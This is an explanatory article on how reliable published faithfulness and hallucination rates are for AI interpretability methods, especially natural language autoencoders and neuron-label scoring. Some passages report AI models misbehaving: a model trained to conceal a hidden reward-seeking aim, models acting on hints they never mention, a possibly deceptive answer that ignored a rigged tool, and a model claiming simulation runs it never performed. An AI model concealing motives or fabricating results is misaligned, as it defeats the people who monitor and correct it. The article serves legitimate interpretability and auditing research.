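# Checking Reported Faithfulness and Hallucination Rates of AI Model Explanations

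## What a model explanation claims and when a claim is invented

A language model such as Claude or GPT turns text into numbers, calculates with them and turns the result back into text. Nobody can follow the calculation by looking at the numbers, so researchers have built methods that describe in ordinary words what the model represents at some point or why it gave a particular answer. Below, "explanation" means any such description. The developers of these methods often publish figures for how frequently the explanations are true of the model and how frequently they mention something the model does not have. How useful these figures are depends on what the developers counted as a claim and what they compared it with.

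Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token then passes through a series of layers. Each layer calculates a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and sends it to the next layer. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. A large model has dozens of layers, so even a ten-word question produces hundreds of activations.

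In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public introduction to one explanation method, Anthropic compares activations to neural activity in the brain and writes that they "encode Claude's thoughts". Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is a matter of debate. An activation does carry information about the text, but an explanation can be wrong about whether a given activation amounts to a thought, a belief or an intention.

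### Four kinds of explanation

Some methods produce a passage of text about a single activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic. One language model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. The developers can then measure how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original.

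Other methods label a single feature, a component inside the model that responds to a particular sort of content. A person or a language model looks at the passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes down what they have in common. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used such automated descriptions, among other evidence, to identify single neurons that detect harmful text.

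An explanation can also be prose based on the output of an analysis tool. The tool calculates, for instance, which sentences of a passage most influenced an answer, and a template or a language model turns the list into a readable statement. Hong and Roth (2026) tried both in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* and instructed the language model to add nothing to the tool's output.

Finally, one can prompt the model to explain its own answer, either by writing out its reasoning beforehand, which researchers call a chain of thought, or by justifying the answer afterwards.

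### Text, activation, computation

An explanation consists of claims, statements that one can judge separately, so it is seldom true or false as a whole. Even claims in the same sentence may be about different things.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an example that Šekrst and Geld discuss. "The question mentions Dallas" is a claim about the input text, and anyone who has the text can check it. "At this point the model represents Texas" is a claim about an activation, and it can't be checked by reading the question, which doesn't contain the word Texas. "The model used its representation of Texas to get the answer Austin" is a claim about the computation behind the output. It could be false even if the claim about the activation is true, since a model may hold information that it never uses.

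Lindsey and colleagues tested the claim about the computation by replacing the feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the features belonged to a substitute network that the researchers had trained to imitate Claude. But the changed answer came from Claude itself, so if the account of the computation had been badly wrong, the prediction would probably have failed.

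Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 produced a messier case. The auditors gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the account that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew from the verbalizer's text, the model had already worked out 491 and went back to that stored answer when the tool returned 492. The text also referred to deception. The researchers then compared the account with an attribution graph, a diagram that shows estimates of how strongly each feature influenced a particular output.

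| Claim | What it is about | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returned 492 | The input text | True; the transcript contains the number |
| The model had already worked out 491 | An activation | Largely supported; the graph has features for "ends with 91" active across the original problem |
| The model used the stored answer instead of the tool's result | The computation | Partly supported; both fed into the answer, the stored one more strongly |
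| The model was being deceptive | The computation | Unsettled; the references appear only at the token where the model gave its answer |

A check against the transcript would confirm that the tool returned 492, but not whether that number helped produce the answer, and a person who had seen only the transcript could have written the claim. The claim that the model used its stored answer "instead" also sounds right to anyone who knows that the answer was 491, but matching the outcome is not evidence of how the model reached it. The researchers' graph of the route later showed that "instead" was a little too strong. On deception, they concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive, because the references came so late. That is a reasonable interpretation of where the words occur, but the graph does not settle whether it is correct.

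A claim that is false about the input text can still reflect something in the activation. In another experiment, the same researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and ran the verbalizer on the line break that follows. The explanation included the claim that the final token was "rabbit". That word had not yet appeared anywhere, so the claim is an invention when checked against the input text. But the researchers suspected that Claude was planning to rhyme on "rabbit". To test this, they changed the rabbit words in the explanation to mouse words and pushed the activation in the corresponding direction. The rhyme changed in roughly half of the attempts, so the false claim was probably a distorted description of something the activation did contain.

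The same explanation also quoted a line about "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt, and no comparable test connects it to anything in the model. A count that compares claims only with the input text would treat the claims about the rabbit and the jacket the same way.

An invented claim names a feature that is absent from what the claim purports to describe. Other authors call this "confabulation" or "hallucination". Applying the definition requires first deciding what the claim purports to describe, and two careful judges could disagree about that for a claim like "final token rabbit".

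### Faithful is not the same as plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the definitions that most later work builds on. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge finds it convincing and so doesn't look further.

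Šekrst and Geld give a more causal definition. They consider an explanation faithful when the role it gives to an internal state is the role that state plays in producing the output. Under this definition, a correct list of what an activation contains would not by itself be a faithful explanation of an answer. For claims that only describe an activation, a looser standard is enough: the claim must be true of the model itself.

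The difference between the two properties is most visible when a model explains its own answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that such explanations are plausible by default because of how developers train the models. In experiments from 2023 and 2025 that Šekrst and Geld cite, researchers slipped a biased hint into the prompt, and models acted on the hint but never mentioned it in their written reasoning. Every sentence of such reasoning might be sensible and even correct about the subject, but the reasoning would still mislead a reader about why the model answered as it did.

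Nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so all measurements of faithfulness use indirect tests, such as changing the prompt, deleting a sentence, or predicting the model's next answer. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Readers therefore need to know which test the developers used to interpret a claim such as "faithful in 80% of cases."

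### A low invented rate can go with a poor explanation

An invented-claim rate is the share of judged claims that are invented. Omissions do not affect it, so a useless method can have a low rate. For example, a method that responded to every activation with "this is part of an English text" would invent almost nothing when applied to English.

Hong and Roth provide a real case. They took 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages and three open models. A separate language model had to predict how each of the three would answer the second question of a pair, first without help and then with an explanation of the answer to the first question. One type of explanation named the word that had most influenced the answer according to an analysis tool. Since a fixed template copied the word straight from the tool's output, it had no opportunity to add anything. It also barely helped: the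 share of exactly correct predictions moved by −0.3, −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points for the three models. When the template named the most influential sentence instead, the gains were 16.9, 9.9 and 14.7 points. Neither template could invent anything relative to the tool, and the difference lay wholly in how much of the relevant evidence reached the reader. (The tool may of course be wrong about the model, in which case a perfect copy of its output passes the error on.)

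Vagueness has a similar effect. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA verbalizer's explanation correctly gave the theme as records of the Joseon dynasty, but was wrong that the text referred to a particular source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, in general, claims about themes were correct more often than claims about details. A verbalizer that stopped at the theme would score better on invention but give the reader less information. An auditor may need the details, for example to find out which file an agent deleted.

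Each of the NLAs that Anthropic trained on its Claude models reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, so its explanations cannot include information that is present only at other layers. This omission is a result of the design and occurs even if the reported rate is accurate.

### Who chose the test

A rate is self-reported when the people who developed a method also measured and published its rate. They chose the texts, the judge (the person or model that labels claims as true or false), the threshold at which something counts, and which results to show. Any of these choices can change the rate, even if no one intends to make the method look better.

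Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied false claims by running the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on text resembling the data that models are first trained on. Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, extracted the claims and judged them. The researchers call Haiku generally reliable but report that it miscategorizes some claims. The verbalizer may invent claims at a different rate on other kinds of text, such as the log of an agent working through a computer network.

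The threshold is easiest to see in a related measurement of how often Claude suspects a test without mentioning it. The researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if their grader flagged even one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reported signs of awareness on 26% of problems. Requiring two flagged explanations would have given the same figure or a lower one. The worked examples on the paper's web page are excerpts selected to familiarize readers with the method, so they are a poor sample for estimating a rate.

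None of this makes a self-reported rate false. The same paper reports the unflattering finding that the verbalizers make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers also released their code and trained NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can repeat the measurements on those models with texts and judges they choose.

### Why the rates matter now

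In May 2026 Anthropic still described NLAs as too expensive for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. He described growing urgency to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect a model's activations directly. A day earlier, the UK AI Security Institute cautioned in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring AI systems that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

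Recent models make it more urgent to check claims about a model's computation. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model writes down less, an overseer has to rely more on reading its activations. Lindsey also notes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Explanations of that thinking make claims about the computation, but the study of false claims that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May covers only claims about the input text.

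## How developers of natural language autoencoders measure their own method

There is no ground truth for what an activation contains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not train a verbalizer by marking its explanations right or wrong. Instead, they trained it to reduce the distance between an activation and the copy that the reconstructor makes from the explanation. They then ran separate checks on whether the explanations were informative, readable and true, but only one of these checks counts false claims.

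### From an activation to text and back

An NLA involves three copies of one language model. The target is the copy whose activations the researchers want to explain, and they leave it unchanged. They train the other two, the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The reconstructor starts with only the layers up to the one the NLA reads.

The verbalizer's prompt instructs it to act as a researcher and describe the content of a vector in four or five short snippets. A language model normally looks up a list of numbers for each token before its first layer. For one placeholder token in this prompt, the software instead inserts the target's activation, multiplied by a fixed constant. The verbalizer then writes its explanation token by token, picking each one at random according to the probabilities it calculates. A second run on the same activation can therefore produce different claims.

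The reconstructor receives the explanation inside a short fixed prompt. It runs this text through its layers, then uses a formula learned in training to convert the numbers at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. Neither the reconstructor nor the model that writes the explanation receives the passage that the target model was processing.

The researchers scale all activations to length 1 before comparing them, so the score depends only on their direction. Conveying an activation's original length in the explanation does not improve the score.

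### A start from summaries by Claude

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never processed an activation in place of a word, so the developers began with a stage they call the warm start. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each text up to the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

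Opus had to do more than summarize the text. Its instructions were to name the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. One passage described arrests at the Korean court in 1519 and broke off partway through a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty needed completing and that the story was moving on to the next day's cabinet meeting.

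Opus had read the passage but had no access to the activation. The verbalizer therefore learned its writing style, including its statements about what the model expects, from guesses Opus made based on the passage. A sentence in that style may look like a report on the model's internal state even when the verbalizer has only learned that such sentences usually come next.

The developers acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. To limit these biases, they used mostly pretraining-style text, which contains no AI assistant whose motives Opus could speculate about. Such text made up about 95% of the corpus for the Claude NLAs. For the open models, half of the activations in the next stage came from chats. The choice of summaries has lasting effects. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside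 test, found that an NLA that started from deliberately false summaries still made almost only false claims at the end of training.

### The reconstruction score

The next stage, reinforcement learning, trains the verbalizer with rewards instead of example explanations. On the open models, the verbalizer writes a group of explanations for the same activation. The reconstructor turns each one back into an activation, and the smaller the error, the higher the reward. Training then makes the higher-scoring explanations in the group more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour helps keep the verbalizer's text readable. In the same step, the reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from the new explanations.

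Let h be the original activation and ĥ the reconstructor's guess. The training loss is

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. It is averaged over many activations and over the explanations the verbalizer writes for them.

A raw error of this kind is hard to interpret, because activations at some layers vary more than at others. The developers therefore compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

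FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

For example, if guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA gave an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0.

FVE is typically 0.3–0.4 after the warm start, and it reached 0.6–0.8 by the end of training in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. It rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

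The FVE formula contains no term for truth, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of an explanation's claims are true. The developers state that nothing in the objective requires an explanation to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE went up.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) is a follow-up to the original work, to which Mossing had contributed. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and gave it only the last 12 tokens of the input text, with no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. Much of a respectable score can therefore come from the last few words of the input, which anyone with the transcript can read.

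### Tasks with known answers

To test whether explanations become more informative during training, the developers chose five settings where they could predict some information an activation should contain, then checked whether a reader could recover it from the explanation. They ran these tests on NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at several stages of training.

One task is to classify the input text, and another is to choose its true continuation. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, put the Claude NLAs' scores at about 78–86% on classification and 93–98% on continuation. They had to build their own versions of the tasks because the developers have not released the evaluation code. In their classification task, a judge that sees only the explanation answers questions about the text's topic,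 sentiment or grammatical tense. In their continuation task, the judge chooses the true continuation from ten candidates.

The developers also tested whether explanations reveal user traits implied by the conversation, such as gender or occupation, and whether an assistant had deliberately given a poor answer out of ethical concern. In another task, which involved hints, each transcript contained about 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking one option per question. The square always marked the correct option in some transcripts and always marked a wrong one in others. An explanation passed if it accurately conveyed whether the square marked the right answer.

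Scores on these tasks improved with training for all three models, but some of the gains were small. On classification, the NLA for Opus 4.6 scored 83% after the warm start, when the verbalizer had learned only from Claude's summaries, and 86% after further training. The developers suggest that information missing from the explanations may be absent from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the test is noisy.

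The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but did best on four of the five tasks. The developers point out that the target models differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason to be wary of ranking NLAs for different models by FVE.

The developers also concede that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all of these tasks. The scores are useful for comparing stages of training, but they cannot show that an overseer learns more from an NLA than from the transcript. The tasks don't penalize fabrication, so an explanation could give the correct topic, contain three invented names and an invented quotation, and still count as a success.

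### Information about the text or about the model

The hint task tests whether an explanation reveals a fact about the transcript, namely whether a square marks the correct option, rather than why the model gave its answer. Bazzani and Mossing designed a version that tests whether the hint influenced the model's answer. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. If the model now answered correctly, the hint had influenced it; if it gave the same wrong answer, the hint had not. A judge then had to use the explanation of the activation at the final mark to decide whether the hint had influenced the model.

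The set contained 438 cases of each type, matched for difficulty. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method raised it substantially. They suspect that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt, in which case better training would not help.

They also tested whether NLA explanations give information that the transcript alone would not. Qwen3-8B had to guess the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's writer, using either the text itself or NLA explanations of several activations from it. It did better with the explanations under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The explanations therefore provided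 information that a weak model could not readily report, but a stronger reader would have needed them less.

The same experiments qualify the finding that explanations become more informative with training. Across 12 runs on Qwen3-8B, every measure improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction and some other measures kept improving, but scores fell on the book-period test and on a test of whether explanations mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace information an auditor wants with information that helps the reconstructor more. They studied a much smaller model than Opus 4.6 and mostly different tasks, so their results do not contradict the original curves. But a developer who reports only the final FVE could miss such a decline.

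### A search for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method in an auditing game, which comes closer to real use. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of doing whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

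An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model and won if its report established that the model knew the biases were a documented phenomenon. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the model.

That is a clear improvement, though the agents still failed in most attempts. Success also depended on which layer the NLA read. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced references to reward models, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. Because the verbalizer began as a copy of the deceptive model, it also had some implicit knowledge of the invented documents. The developers acknowledge this and regard the result as the NLA drawing out the model's knowledge. It is hard to be sure how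 much of the text came from the activation rather than the verbalizer's own memory.

The developers also added a clause to the grading rubric to reward evidence from inside the model, because they thought an earlier version gave it too little credit. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the automatic grader agreed with them, and then kept it fixed for all runs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), tools that split an activation into many separate features, could also have benefited from the clause, but they did not reliably help the agents. But the game measures whether one useful clue turns up somewhere in a long investigation, and it does not penalize the false claims an agent has to read along the way.

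### Hidden codes, features and style

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that conveys the activation through something other than the ordinary meaning of the words. To check for such a code, the developers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, then measured how far FVE fell. It fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so they concluded that there was little evidence of a hidden code.

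The result makes it unlikely that the explanations carry a hidden code in their choice or order of words. It is weaker evidence against a code made of false statements. If an explanation wrongly mentions a certain king, its French translation mentions the same king, and the reconstructor can still use the name.

Compressing the explanation to two or three sentences also lowered FVE substantially, as did rewriting it to remove contradictions. The developers attribute the loss to the removal of information, which seems right. But contradictory claims cannot all be true, so some of the information that helped the reconstructor was probably in false claims.

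Another check compared explanations with SAE features, which researchers can label by their content. The developers found strong agreement overall, but they warn that the comparison is imprecise because the features tend to represent broader concepts than the explanations' claims do. For example, a feature for Korean history would fit both a correct claim about a Korean dynasty and an invented claim about one of its kings, so agreement supports an explanation's theme but doesn't confirm its details.

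Writing quality got steadily worse during training. This did not surprise the developers, because they never rewarded good writing. In informal experiments, removing a mathematical adjustment to the reward made the text clearer and more coherent at the same FVE, but slowed training. Poor writing also makes false claims harder to count, because a judge must first work out what a garbled sentence means.

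### Counting false claims

In the count for the Opus 4.6 NLA on pretraining-like text, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the text supported each claim, how specific the claim was, and, if the claim was false, whether it was still related to the subject. The judge worked from the text alone, so "true" means supported by the text.

The original presents the rates by specificity in a chart; *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the values below.

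| Type of claim | Example | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

By these figures, more than a third of the claims about themes and roughly three-quarters of the claims about names and details were false. Most of the false claims still had some connection to the text. In the earlier example, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" is the Korean title of the dynasty's official annals.

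An example from Bazzani and Mossing has the same pattern. Their input was an announcement by a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize and broke off after the words "raise awareness of". The verbalizer correctly described an event to promote Korean at an American university and quoted the end of the passage almost exactly. But it placed the event at Loyola Chicago and attributed it to a student organization at UC Berkeley. A reader would learn what sort of text the model was processing but be misled about which university was involved.

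A single overall rate would hide this. Suppose an explanation makes one claim about a theme, two about names and five about details, and each is true at the rate given in the table. On average, about 30% of the claims would be true. Adding two more claims about themes would raise the figure to about 37%, even though the claims about names and details would be no more reliable.

The rate of false claims stayed flat during training, so the developers infer that reinforcement learning probably does not directly encourage fabrication. This is reasonable for the three Claude models, but it may not hold for others, because false claims became more frequent when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models.

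Bazzani and Mossing counted differently. They took one explanation at a random position in each of 1,000 documents, a third of which were chats. Claude Opus 4.8 divided each explanation into claims about the text, claims about what might come next, and claims that no one could check. Accuracy is the share of correct claims among those about the text that the judge could mark correct or incorrect. Bazzani and Mossing covered a wider range of material than the earlier count and made explicit what they left out. They also used a different judge and target model, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for Opus 4.6.

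### Repetition across tokens

NLA explanations contain so many false details that readers need a way to decide which claims to trust. The developers ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often the claims made at the final token also appeared at earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

The developers have used repetition across explanations to investigate a model's behavior. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. In one case that ended with a reply in Russian, explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, references to the language of the eventual reply recurred, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The developers suspected faulty training examples and later found some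 in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. That discovery supports the explanations much more strongly than the repetition does, which mainly helped the developers decide where to look.

Explanations from neighbouring tokens are also not independent evidence, because the same verbalizer produced them all, with the same tendencies, from activations that may have much in common. Specificity may also explain part of the effect, since themes last for many tokens and claims about them are more often true to begin with. And a correct claim may appear only once. In the case of the rigged tool that returned 492, references to deception occurred only at the token where the model gave its answer. A rule that favours repetition would discount them whether or not they were accurate.

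### Deleting a claim

Another possible test uses the reconstructor. If a claim describes something in the activation, removing it from the explanation should make the reconstruction worse. The developers deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in error. On average, removing a true claim increased the error more than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing those related to the text increased the error more than removing unrelated ones.

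These are differences between averages, and the developers describe them as noisy on individual transcripts. They call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". If an explanation states the same true thing twice, deleting one of the two sentences may change the error very little. A false claim can reduce the error if it points the reconstructor towards the right subject, as an invented king of the Joseon dynasty still indicates Korean history. An auditor who kept only the claims whose deletion increased the error would discard some true statements and keep some false ones.

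The share of false claims did not fall during training, although one would expect training to favour true claims if they help the reconstructor more. The developers note this discrepancy but do not explain it.

### What the developers concede

The developers' counts leave out claims about the model's thinking. They write that a reader who cannot take the checkable claims about the input literally will naturally doubt these claims too. Anthropic also notes in its public introduction that invented details are easy to catch against the original text, while errors about internal reasoning are harder to verify. The 64% for themes therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an explanation is right about a plan or a suspicion. The developers looked for other evidence for some of these claims, for instance by changing the prompt or steering the model, but they do not derive an error rate from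 it.

The developers also acknowledge that the verbalizer is a full language model and could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. They cannot tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement. SAEs and probes (small classifiers that read one property from an activation) apply simple linear operations and are presumably less able to add unsupported information, but they may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

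Some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with an implanted trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe that trigger, even if another tool could detect it. The developers are uncertain whether an NLA would find safety-relevant information of this kind. Counting false claims would not reveal the problem, because an explanation can omit such information without containing a false claim.

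More training could worsen failures that have so far been mild. The verbalizer sometimes quotes sentences from the input, which helps reconstruction but gives the reader no new information. It cannot copy the whole input, because explanations are shorter than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer than that. But in an experimental version that reads 12 neighbouring activations, Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations copied 11.2 consecutive tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Accurate quotations would raise the share of true claims without making the explanation more informative about the model.

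Explaining every token of a transcript becomes too expensive to be practical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Auditors often examine longer logs, so they have to choose which parts to explain. Their conclusions about a long log then depend on those choices as well as on the accuracy of the explanations.

### Use in later audits

Anthropic has continued to use NLAs to assess new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a Claude-based investigator that reads transcripts with the help of an NLA and looks for places where the model's internal state seems to differ from what it wrote. Claude groups the findings, and people review the groups. The investigator rates each finding on a five-point scale for how much it reveals about the model's motives.

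The card's account of this work gives examples but no rate of false claims. Readers can't calculate a rate from it because the investigator mostly examined transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning. In one example, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it had no tool for running code. The NLA's explanations described the passage as a fabricated summary and indicated that the model had never run the simulation. The transcript confirms that no run took place. Anthropic also concludes that the model knew it was making the result up, but the transcript cannot confirm this.

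## What the reported scores mean for other kinds of explanation

An NLA's reconstruction score compares two activations. Developers of other methods compare explanations with the texts that activate a feature, the output of an analysis tool, a secret that researchers planted in a model, or the model's answers to further questions. In each case, an invented claim lowers the score only if it conflicts with the material used for comparison. A score of 90% for one method may therefore measure something very different from a score of 90% for another.

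### Predicting when a neuron fires

A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's layers, with one activation strength for each token. An SAE feature combines many of the model's numbers but also has one strength per token. A label such as "references to Colorado" implies that the strength will be high in texts about Colorado and low elsewhere.

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI turned such predictions into a test called simulation scoring. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes it, GPT-4 read five excerpts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and wrote a label. GPT-4 then received only the label and some new text, and estimated the neuron's strength at every token. The score is the correlation between the estimated and the actual strengths:

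r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) ÷ √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

Here a is the actual strength at a token, s is the simulated strength, a bar marks an average, and the sums run over all the tokens in the test. The score r is 1 if the two strengths rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Doubling every simulated strength leaves r unchanged, so the score measures how well a label predicts the pattern of activation but not its size. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had labels that scored 0.8 or more.

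The research group EleutherAI points out that simulation scoring favours broad labels. If a feature responds to the word "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator could mark every "stop" as active and still get a high correlation.

Detection scoring is a simpler test in which a judge receives the label and a set of passages and decides which passages contain the feature, without estimating anything for individual tokens. A common measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating passages that the judge accepts and the share of other passages that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

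Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado, but its label reads "references to Colorado or Utah". The judge will still accept every passage about Colorado. If the other passages are random, few will mention Utah, so the wrong half of the label barely lowers the score. Passages about Utah would reveal the error, but someone has to think to include them.

The third test is input synthesis, in which a language model writes new text based on the label and researchers check whether the text activates the neuron. An unrelated label would almost certainly fail. The label with Utah in it would probably pass, because a text that mentions both states includes the one that activates the neuron.

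### Goodfire's figures for neurons

The interpretability company Goodfire reported results from all three tests in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This was the easy version of the test, because the comparison was with random text.

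Their simulation test goes further than a correlation. Switching a neuron off damages the model's performance, and the researchers found that the judge's simulated strengths could repair 73% of the repairable damage. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were repairable, 73% would mean about 5.8 units. This measure weights each mistake by its effect on the model.

The 73% applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so the restriction is sensible, but claims about what a neuron does when it fires weakly remain untested. In the synthesis test, the judge wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a description that misidentifies what the neuron responds to. The description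 could still be incomplete. The same study mentions a Colorado neuron with a rare second function related to tornadoes, which texts about Colorado might never reveal.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that such results depend heavily on the texts used. It proposes tests on gibberish, on malicious prompts and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and suggests checking whether an explanation tells a reader more than the prompt does. The objection doesn't contradict any of Goodfire's figures, but it matters for auditing because the behaviour that worries an auditor tends to occur on unusual inputs.

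### How much of a score comes from the label

Some label scores are high for reasons unrelated to the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied fuzzing, a variant of detection in which software marks some tokens in each passage and the judge decides whether they fit the label. The test items came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their labels and scores. The way the software built the items left an average of 3.6 marked tokens in passages that did not activate the feature, compared with 1.9 in passages that did.

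A rule that counted the marks without using the labels reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. The rule had one advantage, since Chen supplied the number of marks in the non-activating passages. A second rule without that information still scored 0.902 on 500 more features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

Simulation scores have a similar weakness. Neuronpedia's stored passages are short windows cut around the token with the strongest activation, which is at the exact centre in 91.3% of cases. Always guessing the centre token gives a correlation of 0.732 without any label. On windows cut at random positions, one simulator scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain information about the features, but a correlation of 0.7 on centred windows would not prove this.

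Chen's experiments show that a developer should report what a rule without access to the label would score on the same items. They do not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Chen also does not conclude that the language models were exploiting these patterns. Removing the clues in the marks left one judge's score about the same.

Scores also vary with choices unrelated to the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random sample of example passages, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, for each of four metrics and in both models. For simulation scoring on the smaller model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

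Detection was the most stable metric, and its average on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But the ten highest-scoring features in one random sample had no reliable overlap with the ten highest in another. So an average can be reproducible when individual feature scores are not, which is a problem for an auditor whose conclusion depends on a single label.

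### When a neuron fires and what it does

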